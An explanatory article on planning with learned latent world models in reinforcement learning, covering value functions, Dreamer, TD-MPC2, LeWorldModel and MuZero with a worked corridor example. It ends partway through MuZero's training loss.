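# Planning with learned latent models in reinforcement learning

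## Planning when the rules are given and when they are not

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn reward over time. The program is called the agent, and what it acts in, such as a board game or a room with a robot arm, is called the environment. Some agents plan by computing where different actions would lead and comparing the outcomes before they act. To do this, an agent needs a model of how the environment responds. A programmer can program the rules of chess into the agent, but in many other settings nobody can supply the rules. In one line of research, the agent learns a model instead. It summarises the situation as a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, and learns a function that predicts how each action changes this vector. It then uses these predictions to plan. The best-known example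 is DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2019, which plans this way in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games.

### States, rewards and values

An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At step t, it receives an observation oₜ, such as a camera image or a board position, chooses an action aₜ, and receives a reward rₜ, which is a single number. The environment also has an underlying state sₜ, which includes everything about its present condition that affects what can happen next. Once the state is known, the earlier history does not improve predictions of the future. This is the Markov property, and a problem with such states, actions and rewards is a Markov decision process. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, often simplifies further by assuming that the observation reveals the state completely. This is false for most cameras and screens, but the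 assumption is harmless while introducing the vocabulary.

A simple example is a corridor of three cells in a row, A, B and G. The agent has two actions, left and right. Right moves it from A to B and from B to G. Left moves it from B to A, or leaves it in A if it is already there. The step from B into G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish. Every other step gives 0. The corridor also has a lamp that switches on or off at random at each step and affects neither movement nor reward. The agent observes both its cell and the lamp, so there are four possible states before the episode ends: A or B, with the lamp on or off.

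Two functions define the rules of any such environment. The transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward function R(s, a) gives the expected reward for taking a in s. In the corridor, movement is certain and only the lamp is random.

The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

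Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … = rₜ + γ Gₜ₊₁

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, and in this convention the reward for the next step counts in full. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours reaching a reward sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step.

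A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The value function of a policy is the return that it earns on average from each state:

Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, π]

The value of a state therefore depends on the agent's policy. If the agent in the corridor moves left or right with equal probability and γ is 0.9, B has a value of about 0.79 and A about 0.65, and both values are higher under a better policy.

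The return at one step is the reward plus the discounted return at the next, and values inherit this recursion. The result is the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′) ]

For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average:

V∗(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ]

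The expression in brackets is the value of taking action a and then acting optimally. An agent that has V∗ and the two rule functions can act optimally by picking the action that maximizes this expression in each state.

With γ = 0.9, the corridor's optimal values can be calculated by hand. Nothing happens after G, so its value is 0. Moving right from B gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so it is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Moving left from B gives no reward and leads to A, so it is worth 0.9 × V∗(A). The agent can receive the reward of 1 at most once, so V∗(A) is at most 1 and moving left from B is worth at most 0.9. Therefore V∗(B) = 1. Moving right from A gives no reward and leads to B, so it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Moving left from A leaves the agent with the same choice one step later, so it is worth only 0.9 × V∗(A). Therefore V∗(A) = 0.9, and moving left is worth 0.81 from either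 cell.

The lamp does not affect the values. If it behaves like a fair coin, moving from A leads to B with the lamp on half the time and to B with the lamp off the other half. Both states have value 1, so the average is also 1. The environment has four states before the end, but only two different values.

These numbers depend on the discount γ, for which Murphy compares several values on a similar one-dimensional grid. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so A has value 0. With γ = 1, every action in A and B has value 1 because the agent can always reach G later, so the agent can't use the values to choose a direction. With γ = 0.9, the shortest path is the best one.

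### Planning with a model and learning without one

A model is anything that takes a state and an action and returns the next state (or the probabilities of several) and the reward. Planning means computing with a model to find a policy, or just a good next action, without acting in the environment. If the agent has the rules, it doesn't strictly need to learn from experience. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, points out that the learning problem then reduces to a planning problem that the Bellman equations can solve.

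The simplest planning method is value iteration, which the agent can run before it takes any action. It starts with a guess for the value of every state and repeatedly improves the guesses by putting them into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for V∗. Suppose every guess in the corridor starts at 0. The first sweep sets B to 1 and leaves A at 0. The second sets A to 0.9, and the third changes nothing. Each sweep reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the guesses always converge when γ is below 1.

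Sweeping through every state is practical when there are only four, but chess has far too many. Programs for large games instead search forward from the current position and examine only a small part of the possible continuations.

Model-free methods do without p and R altogether. They adjust a value function or a policy directly from the steps that the agent takes. Temporal-difference learning, for instance, applies this update after a step from s to s′ with reward r:

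V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here η is a step size, and the bracket is the difference between the old estimate and the one computed from the latest step. Suppose the agent always goes right from A, all estimates start at 0 and η is 0.5. In the first episode, the step from A to B changes nothing because the estimate for B is still 0, and the step into G then raises B to 0.5. In the second episode, A rises to 0.225 and B to 0.75. The estimates approach 0.9 and 1 over many episodes, whereas value iteration needed two sweeps and no episodes. A table with separate entries for lamp on and lamp off, instead of one entry per cell, would need still more episodes, even though the lamp makes no difference to the values.

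In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent first learns the transitions and rewards from experience and then plans with them. In practice the two phases alternate, so a partly trained model helps decide which data to collect next. This approach can require fewer interactions than model-free methods, which Murphy notes can need a great many before they find a good policy. The difference matters when interactions are hard to collect. In the corridor, an agent that knew movement was certain could learn all the transitions and rewards from four steps, one for each action in each cell, and then plan without further interaction. The drawback is that the learned model may be wrong, which can lead to bad plans.

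An agent that can query the exact rules of its environment can plan without learning a model. A chess program, for example, has the rules in its code. It can take any position, including one that no game has ever reached, compute the exact result of any legal move, and then go back and try another, using only computing time. DeepMind's AlphaZero was given the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and learned which positions were good by playing against itself. In chess, it used the rules to examine about 80,000 positions a second.

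In the usual Atari setup, an agent receives screen images and a score and sends back joystick commands. The game's code contains the exact rules, but the agent has no access to them. To find out what a jump would have done at some point, it has to play until it reaches a similar point and then jump.

Planning is harder for a robot because nobody has written down the rules of its environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists the practical obstacles. Accurate simulators are hard to build for scenes with many different objects, physical contact or people, and behaviour learned in an imperfect simulator may not transfer to the real world. Trials on the real robot are slow and can damage things. The experimenter also cannot always restore the starting conditions and try again, as a chess program does thousands of times a second.

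Zhu classifies these problems by whether the agent has the environment's dynamics and whether it observes the state. A chess agent has the dynamics and observes the state, while the robot usually does neither. Not observing the state changes what a learned model can represent.

### Observation, state and hidden state

A single frame of Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, isn't enough to predict where the ball will be next. If the ball is at column 40 of the screen and was at column 38 one frame ago, it is moving right and will probably be at 42 next. If it was at 42, it is moving left and will probably be at 38. The frame is therefore not a state, because it shows the ball's position but not its velocity. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* uses nearly the same example, in which a video-game player has to work out an object's motion from what the screen shows.

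A simple fix for Pong is frame stacking, in which the agent treats the last few frames together as its state. Two frames are enough to recover a velocity. But frame stacking fails when the missing information is older than the stack. For example, a robot in front of a door may be in any of several rooms with similar doors. To tell which room it is in, it would need to know the route it took to get there, perhaps hundreds of frames ago.

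In principle, the agent could solve the problem exactly by keeping a belief state, a probability for each state the environment might be in, based on the agent's past observations and actions. The agent would update it by Bayes' rule after each step. A policy that acts on the belief state loses nothing by not observing the true state. But Murphy calls computing the belief state and its optimal policy "wildly intractable", and the update requires the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know.

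So most systems leave the summary to a neural network. A neural network is a long chain of simple numerical operations whose parameters training adjusts. Between input and output it computes intermediate vectors, and a hidden state is a vector of this sort that the rest of the system uses as its description of the situation. Some networks compute it afresh from a stack of recent frames. A recurrent network carries it from step to step, combining the old hidden state, the last action and the new observation into the next one:

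zₜ₊₁ = U(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

After training on Pong, some combination of the numbers in z may well track the ball's velocity. But no programmer assigns the numbers their meanings, and working out what they represent takes separate analysis. The technical term "hidden state" refers to the vector inside the network, not to the environment's true state, which is often hidden in the ordinary sense that the agent cannot observe it.

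Murphy splits the recurrent update into two functions. The first, P, predicts what the hidden state should become after an action, and the second corrects this prediction with the new observation. Planning needs only P. An agent can apply P repeatedly to its own output, without new observations, to predict the hidden states that would follow from a sequence of actions it has not taken. It can then compare several such sequences, much as a chess program compares lines of play, but with a trained network in place of the rules of chess.

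Zhu warns against assuming that this network has learned the rules and that its hidden state is a compressed copy of the environment's state. The environment's state changes by the environment's own dynamics, while the agent constructs the hidden state from its observations and actions, and the two need not match one-to-one. In the corridor, a hidden state could record both the cell and the lamp, which would match the environment state for state. It could also record only the cell, or only the number of steps left to G on the shortest path. An agent could plan its way to G equally well with any of the three, but only the first would let it report whether the lamp is on. The definitions above do not determine which of these a network will learn, or whether it will learn something else that happens to work.

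## Choosing what the hidden state is trained to predict

Training repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures its error, so the hidden state comes to hold whatever information reduces that error. Designers therefore influence the hidden state mainly by choosing which predictions the loss measures. The loss can measure how well a decoder rebuilds the observation from the hidden state, how well the model predicts the next hidden state, or only how well it predicts the rewards and values that a planner will use. Many systems combine these. In the corridor from the previous section, the choice affects whether the hidden state holds information about the irrelevant lamp.

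### Rebuilding the observation

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses an observation into a short vector, and a decoder network, which reconstructs the observation from that vector. The two are trained to minimise the difference between the original and the reconstruction. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an autoencoder on game frames, then a recurrent network to predict the next vector from the current vector and action, and then a small controller to choose actions. In one experiment, they trained the controller entirely inside the learned model before it played the real game. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) credits this work with popularising the term "world model".

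When the autoencoder is trained in a separate stage, the game's dynamics and rewards don't influence what it keeps. PlaNet (2019) instead trained the encoder and the dynamics model together from images. Its architecture, the recurrent state-space model, is still the core of DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested on more than 150 tasks in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025).

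The hidden state in this architecture has two parts, a deterministic vector h and a random vector z. At each step the model computes:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)  (the prior)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)  (the posterior)

A recurrent network f updates h from the previous hidden state and the last action. The prior gives a probability distribution over z before the new observation arrives. The posterior gives a second distribution that also uses the observation, and the model draws z from it. Other networks use h and z to reconstruct the observation and predict the reward and whether the episode continues. When the model imagines a future, it has no observations, so it draws z from the prior instead. The prior predicts the next hidden state and the posterior corrects it, which are the two jobs that Murphy separates.

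The deterministic part of the hidden state can carry information over many steps without the noise of repeated sampling, while the random part, z, lets one action have several possible outcomes. PlaNet and the first Dreamer drew z from a Gaussian distribution. *MuDreamer* (2024), a paper on a Dreamer variant without reconstruction, reports that DreamerV2 improved its performance on Atari by switching to categorical variables, each of which takes one of a fixed set of values. DreamerV3 also uses categorical variables.

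The loss that trains all these networks has three terms:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred = − ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q) ‖ p ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q ‖ sg(p) ])

L_pred penalises poor predictions of the observation, the reward and the flag cₜ, which records whether the episode continues. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the prior and posterior agree and grows as they differ. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes training treat the quantity inside it as fixed. L_dyn therefore moves the prior towards the posterior, so the model learns to predict. L_rep, which has a tenth of the weight of L_dyn, moves the posterior towards the prior, so the encoder learns representations that are easier to predict.

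If the two KL terms dominated the loss, the encoder could minimize them by ignoring the observation, since a z that carries no information is trivial to predict. Hafner and colleagues guard against this with the max(1, …) in both terms, a technique called free bits. When the divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), both terms are constant and have no effect on training, so the prediction loss shapes the hidden state.

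Suppose the agent in the corridor moves right from A and finds the lamp on in B. A well-trained prior gives B a probability of 1 and each lamp setting a probability of ½. The posterior gives a probability of 1 to both B and the lamp being on. The divergence between them is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, which is below the threshold, so keeping the lamp in the hidden state adds no penalty. Leaving it out would add about 0.69 nats to the reconstruction loss at every step, because the decoder could do no better than give each setting a probability of ½. Training on reconstruction therefore makes the model store the lamp setting, even though no plan will use it. The hidden state can encode the picture in any way that lets the decoder recover it.

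DreamerV3 uses the same settings for every task. In Minecraft, where a player must find a sequence of 12 items to reach a diamond, every DreamerV3 agent found diamonds within 100 million steps, using no human data and nine days of training on one GPU. DreamerV3 also scored higher than MuZero on the 57-game Atari benchmark with a fraction of the computation.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, return to separate stages with Dreamer 4, using much larger networks. An autoencoder called the tokenizer first learns to rebuild video frames while training hides a random share of each frame from it, up to 90%. Its loss is the squared pixel error plus 0.2 times a measure of perceptual difference. Training then freezes the tokenizer, and a dynamics network learns to predict its vectors by removing noise. For each frame, training mixes the true vector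 z with random noise ε,

z̃ = (1 − τ) ε + τ z,

where τ is between 0 and 1. The network receives z̃, the earlier frames and the actions, and the basic loss is the squared distance between z and its estimate of z. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and cleans it in steps. Typical methods of this kind take 64 steps or more. Dreamer 4 also trains the network to reproduce two small steps with one large one, so that four are enough.

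Dreamer 4 can do most of this pretraining on videos with no record of the player's actions. Rewards are used only afterwards, when fine-tuning adds reward and action outputs to the dynamics network, and a policy then improves by training on futures that the model generates. The tokenizer's vectors thus depend on the pixels alone, as in the 2018 system. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded play, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and it used a hundredth of the data of OpenAI's earlier offline agent. DreamerV3's test was different because it gathered its own experience and had simplified crafting actions.

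### Predicting the next hidden state

A model can also learn to predict its own next hidden state, without a decoder. The target is the encoder's output for the next real observation. Because the encoder and the dynamics function learn together, the encoder can lower the prediction error by making the target easier to predict, without the dynamics function becoming more accurate. Zhu gives the extreme case, in which the encoder returns the same vector c for every input. The dynamics function can then achieve zero prediction error by always returning c, but the hidden state contains no information. This is called collapse. In milder forms, the encoder keeps features that are easy to predict and drops ones that matter for control.

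Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, limit this risk by predicting rewards and values as well. Their agent is for continuous control, where an action is a list of quantities such as joint torques. During training it encodes the first observation of a short recorded sequence, ẑ₀ = enc(o₀), and unrolls its dynamics function d on the recorded actions, ẑₜ₊₁ = d(ẑₜ, aₜ). The loss is

L = Σₜ λᵗ [ ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − sg(enc(oₜ₊₁))‖² + CE(r̂ₜ, rₜ) + CE(q̂ₜ, qₜ) ]

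The squared distance is the consistency loss, which compares the unrolled hidden state with the one encoded from the real observation. The other two terms use cross-entropy (CE), the usual loss for classification, to measure the error in the predicted reward r̂ₜ and the predicted value q̂ₜ of taking action aₜ. The value target qₜ is the actual reward plus the discounted value estimate at the next step, as in temporal-difference learning. Hansen and colleagues sort rewards and values into bins on a logarithmic scale so that the same settings work for tasks whose rewards differ greatly in size. The factor λ, at most 1, reduces the weight of later steps.

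A constant hidden state would minimise the consistency loss, but the reward and value networks would then receive the same input in every situation and predict badly. The stop-gradient also helps prevent a constant hidden state, because training can't pull the target towards the prediction. It doesn't guarantee this, since the same encoder also produces ẑ₀, and why stop-gradients work is not fully understood.

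TD-MPC2 also normalises its hidden state with SimNorm, which splits the vector into groups and rescales each group into positive numbers that add up to 1. At the simplest setting, a group (2, 0, 0) becomes roughly (0.79, 0.11, 0.11). Hansen and colleagues introduced SimNorm to stop gradients from exploding, and found it essential for stable training. SimNorm alone doesn't prevent collapse, because every observation could still map to the same normalised vector.

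The protection against collapse therefore comes largely from the reward. Until an agent in the corridor first reaches G, every reward it sees is 0, so 0 is a consistent estimate of every value and a constant hidden state minimises all three terms. This can last a long time when rewards are sparse, although random initialisation and the details of training may keep the agent's hidden state from collapsing in practice.

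TD-MPC2 outperformed earlier methods across 104 simulated control tasks with a single set of hyperparameters. Hansen and colleagues also trained one agent on 80 tasks at once, and its average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 16.0 with 1 million parameters to 70.6 with 317 million. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control and lists robustness and transfer between tasks as open problems.

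How TD-MPC2 compares with DreamerV3 depends on the tasks. Hansen and colleagues found DreamerV3 numerically unstable on a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions, and weak at lifting and stacking objects. Hafner and colleagues reported that the two methods tied on 20 control tasks when the agents received joint positions and similar measurements, and that DreamerV3 did better when they received images. Each team chose its own benchmarks, so these results don't establish which training signal is better.

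LeWorldModel (LeWM) uses no reward at all. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train it on recorded images and actions, with no information about any task, and later give it a picture of the goal. Its loss has two terms:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ SIGReg(Z)

Here zₜ₊₁ is the encoding of the next frame, ẑₜ₊₁ is the prediction from zₜ and the action, and Z is a batch of encodings. There is no stop-gradient, so training changes both the prediction and the target. SIGReg alone has to prevent collapse, which it does by requiring the encodings to follow a standard Gaussian distribution.

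Testing directly whether vectors of 192 numbers follow a Gaussian is hard, so SIGReg tests them one direction at a time. It projects the whole batch onto 1,024 random directions, which gives a list of numbers for each direction. It then measures how far each list departs from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and averages the results to get the penalty. If the encoder had collapsed, all the numbers in each list would be the same, and the penalty would be large. The method works because two distributions are the same if all their one-dimensional projections match (the Cramér-Wold theorem). With a finite number of directions the check is approximate, but Maes and colleagues found that the number of directions made little difference to performance.

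Like LeWM, PLDM trains its encoder from scratch, but its loss has seven terms and six weights to tune, whereas LeWM has one weight that matters. DINO-WM avoids collapse by using a large pretrained image encoder and freezing it. This prevents training from making the targets easier to predict, but also from adapting the encoder to the dynamics.

Zu, Przystupa and colleagues (2026), in *Σ-LeWM*, interpret LeWM's loss in terms of information. The entropy H of a variable measures its uncertainty. Accurate prediction lowers the uncertainty about the next hidden state given the current one and the action, while SIGReg keeps the overall uncertainty about the next hidden state high. Together, the two terms push up the difference, which is the mutual information:

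I(Zₜ₊₁ ; Zₜ, Aₜ) = H(Zₜ₊₁) − H(Zₜ₊₁ | Zₜ, Aₜ)

On this reading, LeWM's training favours features that vary a lot but are predictable. The corridor's lamp varies but isn't predictable. If one coordinate of the hidden state were +1 for lamp on and −1 for lamp off, the best prediction would be 0 and the squared error would be 1 at every step. Training can remove this error by dropping the lamp from the hidden state, provided that other features vary enough to satisfy SIGReg. A clock on the corridor wall would be just as useless for reaching G, but it would be easy to predict, so training would favour keeping it.

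The loss also does not determine the directions of the hidden state's axes. Rotating every hidden state in the same way changes neither the distances between vectors nor the shape of a standard Gaussian. Two trained copies of LeWM could therefore encode the same information even if none of their individual coordinates match.

When Zu and colleagues retrained LeWM, it reached its goal in 90.0% of trials on Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block into position), 90.9% on Two-Room (navigation), 86.0% on Reacher (controlling a two-joint arm), and 66.5% on Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm). Random actions succeeded in 43.6% of Cube trials, so the Cube result is weaker than it sounds. Zu and colleagues then added losses for predicting the previous hidden state from the next one and for identifying the action that connects them, which raised success to 82.6% on Cube and 94.5% on Push-T.

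Maes and colleagues found that LeWM did worse than PLDM and DINO-WM on Two-Room, the simplest of their tasks. They suggest that hidden states for a scene in which so few things vary can't easily match a 192-dimensional Gaussian. But a linear probe recovered the agent's position equally well from LeWM and PLDM, with a correlation of 0.996 for both. LeWM's hidden state therefore had the information that matters most for this task, and the problem may be how the hidden state is arranged, the dynamics function or the planner.

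Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object in *Representation World Model* that the Gaussian is a fixed assumption that may become restrictive with more data and more varied tasks. They instead prevent collapse with inverse dynamics, where a network has to recover the action from two neighbouring hidden states, which is impossible if all hidden states are the same. Their system has no dynamics function. It draws a straight line from the current hidden state to the goal's and derives actions from that line, with an average success rate of 98.25% on the same four tasks. The published LeWM figures they list average 85.75%, but come from a separate evaluation. The result challenges latent prediction as a training signal, at least on short tasks where the agent has a picture of the goal.

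### Predicting only what planning uses

A planner that compares actions by their rewards and values never looks at an image or at the individual coordinates of a hidden state. The loss can therefore score rewards and values alone. In simplified form, for a hidden state unrolled over K steps,

L = Σₖ [ (r̂ₖ − rₖ)² + (v̂ₖ − Gₖ)² ]

where k runs over the steps, rₖ is the actual reward and Gₖ is the return from that point on, or an estimate of it.

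In the corridor, the hidden state could be a single number n, the number of steps on the shortest path to G, which is 2 in A and 1 in B. The dynamics function subtracts 1 for a move right and returns 2 for a move left from either cell. The reward is 1 when n goes from 1 to 0 and otherwise 0, and the optimal value is 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which gives 0.9 in A and 1 in B. This model predicts rewards and optimal values without error, although it doesn't record the lamp. A model that also recorded the lamp would have the same loss, so whether a trained model records it depends on the network and the course of training.

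Three systems developed this approach before MuZero. The predictron (Silver and colleagues, 2016) unrolled a hidden state over several internal steps, added the rewards it predicted along the way to a predicted final value, and was trained end to end so that the total matched the true return. Its internal rewards didn't have to match real ones, and an internal step didn't have to correspond to a step in the environment. Because it had no actions, it could only evaluate a situation under a fixed policy.

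Value prediction networks (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) added actions as an input to the dynamics function, and their loss compares predicted rewards with the actual ones. This lets the agent look a few steps ahead along different courses of action and choose between them.

TreeQN (Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) made the lookahead part of the network. Starting from the current hidden state, it expands every action to a fixed depth, combines the predicted rewards and values back up the tree, and outputs a value for each action available now. Training backpropagates through the entire tree, so the learned model improves at the calculation the agent uses it for. MuZero later added policy predictions and used a much deeper, selective search.

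In the DreamerV3 paper's comparisons, DreamerV3 beat MuZero on the full Atari benchmark. But EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that adds a consistency loss, scored best on Atari100k, which allows about two hours of play per game. Hafner and colleagues caution that this comparison is difficult because EfficientZero also resets game levels early.

### What each signal keeps and loses

The usual objection to reconstruction is that it wastes capacity, and Wang and colleagues note that a model trained to predict pixels may spend much of its capacity on texture and lighting. Hansen and colleagues add that accurate long-range prediction of raw observations is hard and doesn't necessarily lead to good control. An advantage of reconstruction is that people can look at the decoded predictions as images. Wang and colleagues point out that a purely latent model hides the structure needed to judge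 whether its predictions are physically plausible.

Reconstruction can also lose things that matter. The ball in Pong takes up about 8 of the screen's 33,600 pixels, so a decoder that replaces it with background makes a very small error. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained five agents whose models learn to predict or rebuild images, froze the models, and let an independent policy play inside them. In DreamerV3's model the ball disappeared. The other models had faults such as balls that reversed direction for no reason. The decoder is unlikely to be the only problem in DreamerV3's model. A hidden state can still track a ball that the decoder fails to draw, but a new policy trained on the frozen model's hidden states scored −20.9 in the real game, where the minimum is −21 and the original agent had scored −5.5.

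Lu and colleagues then added a loss for the average squared error inside the ball's region, which makes the ball's size irrelevant. They retrained the models on a fixed set of recorded games and trained new policies on the images each model generated. The average score rose from −19.2 to −13.4 for DreamerV3, and by 8.6 to 12.0 points for three other models. The fifth model's score stayed at −21, probably because the model responded poorly to actions, which a sharper ball doesn't fix. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Lu and colleagues chose the new loss's weight using the same scores they report. The fix also requires a person to specify in advance that the ball matters. A loss on rewards and values provides this information without human input, since the ball determines who scores.

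Rewards give a model little to learn from. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels gives it 12,288 numbers to predict at each step, while the reward gives it one, which is often 0. In Minecraft, the agent is rewarded for finding 12 items in an episode of up to 36,000 steps. Hafner and colleagues tested which losses mattered in DreamerV3 by stopping either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses from shaping the hidden state, on 14 tasks. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction loss. This is good evidence that reward and value signals alone were too weak for that agent. It is weaker evidence against systems that don't use reconstruction, because Hafner and colleagues developed DreamerV3 around reconstruction and did not replace it with a consistency loss.

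The signals also differ in how well the hidden state transfers to a new task. Suppose the agent starts getting a reward for going left in the corridor when the lamp is on. A hidden state that records only the number of steps remaining to G omits the lamp, so the encoder needs retraining. A hidden state trained by reconstruction already includes the lamp, so only the reward and value networks need more training. Dreamer 4 uses this by learning from video first and adding tasks later. LeWM can pursue a new goal without retraining if it is given a picture of the goal and its hidden state captures what distinguishes that goal.

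TD-MPC2 shows that a hidden state shaped partly by reward can transfer too. Hansen and colleagues trained an agent on 70 tasks and then fine-tuned it on 10 others. After 20,000 steps on a new task, it scored about twice as high as an agent trained from scratch. The 70 training tasks had many different rewards, and predicting them all requires the hidden state to hold far more information than predicting any one of them would.

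| System | What the loss scores | What guards against collapse | The corridor's lamp | Main weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Observation, reward, end of episode, next random state | Reconstruction, with free bits | Kept | Can lose small objects that matter | Diamonds in Minecraft from its own play |
| Dreamer 4 | Video frames first, then their encoded vectors, then rewards and actions | Reconstruction, then a frozen tokenizer | Kept | Pixels alone decide what the tokenizer keeps | Diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone |
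| TD-MPC2 | Next hidden state, reward, value | Reward and value losses, helped by the stop-gradient | Not required | Weak protection while rewards are all zero | Score of 70.6 out of 100 for one agent on 80 tasks |
| LeWM | Next hidden state | SIGReg | Penalised as unpredictable | May keep predictable but useless features | 66.5% to 90.9% success on four tasks, as measured by Zu and colleagues |
| Predictron, value prediction networks, TreeQN, MuZero | Rewards and values, plus the policy in MuZero | Differences in reward and value | Not required | Thin signal, tied to the training task | MuZero scored below DreamerV3 on 57 Atari games |

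## Training a model from reward, value and policy alone

MuZero predicts rewards and values, as value prediction networks did, and also predicts the policy. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in a 2019 preprint, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, and published a revised version under the same title in *Nature* in 2020. Before MuZero, agents that planned with learned models had done worse on Atari than good model-free agents.

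### Three functions

MuZero consists of three functions, each a neural network. The papers write s for the hidden state, but here s remains the environment's true state and z the hidden state:

z₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)  (representation)

r̂ₖ, zₖ = g(zₖ₋₁, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁)  (dynamics)

pₖ, v̂ₖ = f(zₖ)  (prediction)

The representation function h turns the observations up to the present time t into a hidden state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. Applying it k times gives zₖ, the hidden state k steps ahead. The prediction function f takes zₖ and returns a policy pₖ, which gives a probability for each action, and a value v̂ₖ. The dynamics function is deterministic, so it can't represent the corridor's lamp as random.

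In practice, h receives only the last 8 positions in Go and shogi, the last 100 in chess, where some draws depend on earlier positions, and the last 32 frames and actions in Atari. The Atari hidden state has 9,216 numbers, about a hundredth as many as the frames it summarises. In Go, the hidden state has 256 numbers for each of the board's 361 points, which is more than enough to store the whole position.

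### One training cycle

Training starts with the agent playing games. At each move, h encodes the observations, and then a Monte Carlo tree search, described in the next section, tries sequences of actions in the learned model. The search runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It produces two results used later in training: πₜ, the share of simulations that began with each action, and νₜ, the average value the search found.

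The agent then samples its real action with probability proportional to the action's visit count in the search, raised to the power 1/T. If the search visited one action 40 times and another 10 times, T = 1 gives the first a probability of 80%, and T = 0.25 gives it 99.6%. In Atari, T falls from 1 to 0.25 during training, so the agent explores less as it improves.

The agent stores every observation, action, reward, πₜ and νₜ in a buffer. The buffer holds the last million board games, or the last 125,000 Atari sequences of 200 moves each. Meanwhile, a separate process trains the networks on this data and publishes new parameters to the playing agents every 1,000 training steps.

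Each training example starts from a position in the buffer. Training samples positions uniformly in board games, but in Atari it samples a position more often the further the search's value was from the return computed afterwards. The representation function encodes the observations up to that position as a hidden state. The dynamics function then unrolls this state for five steps along the actions the agent took, without searching or using later observations. The prediction function takes each of the six hidden states as input, and training compares the predictions with three kinds of target.

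The reward target is the reward the environment gave. The policy target, πₜ₊ₖ, is the share of search visits each action received at the corresponding move. Schrittwieser (2020) explains in *MuZero Intuition* that a search combines many value estimates and so usually yields a better policy than the network's first guess. Training the network to match the search's policy improves that guess, which improves the next search. Because the search itself relies on the network's predictions, the network could not learn what wins games from the policy target alone. That information comes from the environment, through the rewards and the value target.

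The value target is the n-step return. It adds up n real rewards and then uses the search's value for the position reached:

yₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ νₜ₊ₙ

In Atari, n is 10 and the discount γ is 0.997. In board games, the sum runs to the end of the game with no discounting, so the target is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

Suppose the agent in the corridor starts in A, chooses left, which leaves it in A, then moves right twice and reaches G. With γ = 0.9 and n = 2, the value target for the start is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × ν, where ν is the search's value for B. If an early search gives ν = 0.8, the target is 0.648. With n = 3, the sum includes the final reward, so the target is the agent's actual return, 0.81. With a larger n, the target depends less on the network's estimates and more on what the agent happened to do. The table gives the targets for the whole episode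 with n = 3, assuming the search ranked moving right highest in both cells.

| Step k | Action before it | Cell | Reward target | Value target | Policy target (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | A | – | 0.81 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| 1 | Left | A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| 2 | Right | B | 0 | 1 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| 3 | Right | G | 1 | 0 | – |

A has two different value targets because the agent wasted its first move. Over many episodes, the prediction for A settles near the average of its targets, and it approaches 0.9 as the agent stops moving left. The column of cells is only for the reader and isn't used in training.

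### The loss

The full loss for one example is

L = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ) + Σₖ₌₀ᴷ ℓᵛ(yₜ₊ₖ, v̂ₖ) + Σₖ₌₁ᴷ ℓʳ(rₜ₊ₖ₋₁, r̂ₖ) + c‖θ‖²

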